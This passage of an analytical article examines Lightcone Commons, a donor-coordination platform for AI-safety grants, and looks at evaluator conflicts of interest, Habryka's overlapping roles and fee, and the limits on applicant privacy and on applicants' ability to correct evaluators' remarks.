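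Conflicts of interest are built into the platform. The seven included MIRI's president, Nate Soares; its co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky; and Epoch AI's chief strategy officer, Yafah Edelman. Mowshowitz raises money for a policy nonprofit, Balsa Research. In December, *Giving Tuesday* (Mowshowitz, 2026) opened with Balsa's appeal for $650,000 and also advised donors on Lightcone Commons. Parikh was an evaluator in the first round and led two of its funders.

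Habryka has the most roles. He runs the platform, selects most of its evaluators and is one himself. If funders can't agree on a final list, he may arrange a compromise or remove one of the funders. He also heads Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that operates the platform and received the largest combined award in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 Main Round. A reader of Mowshowitz's post wondered why an organisation that so often seemed short of money was starting a service to coordinate donors. The platform's 3 per cent fee could ease that shortage, as it would bring in $600,000 from a $20 million round before discounts.

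Habryka places no restrictions on which organisations an evaluator can recommend, which, taken literally, includes the evaluator's own employer. He relies on funders to see what evaluators recommend and decide whom to trust. That is a real check for a donor like Tallinn, who has watched many of these people make choices for years. It is a weaker one for a newcomer who spends the suggested ten hours, because much of that time would go on learning who works where. It is somewhat reassuring that the Survival and Flourishing Fund's Main Track gave MIRI very little in 2025, although Soares was one of its recommenders. A public rule that evaluators can't direct money to their own organisations would still have little downside for the platform.

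Mowshowitz was more worried about how the role might affect evaluators. In a job that is supposed to take 30 hours, he could be directing sums comparable to his lifetime earnings, and people who want that money have a reason to be less honest with him. He hasn't seen this happen at the Survival and Flourishing Fund and has become less concerned, but he plans to keep watching for it.

The shared pool saves applicants a great deal of work, because one form can reach funders they have never heard of, but it also gives them less privacy. Lightcone Commons' *Apply* says that funders, evaluators and direct grantors can all see an application by default, and may share it with outside referees or reveal publicly that someone applied. It advises applicants to leave highly sensitive information off the form and ask evaluators to contact them for it.

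Evaluators' comments can also stay visible to others in later rounds, but applicants can't see them. A mistaken remark about an applicant's competence could therefore reach many funders, and the applicant couldn't correct it. Previously, someone the Long-Term Future Fund rejected could try Manifund and get a fresh reader. It helps that evaluators have no vetoes, because one enthusiastic evaluator can still get a project funded whatever the others have written. The Transformative AI Fund offers a second opinion outside the platform, although Lundin was also due to make recommendations on the old fund's money in the first Lightcone Commons round.
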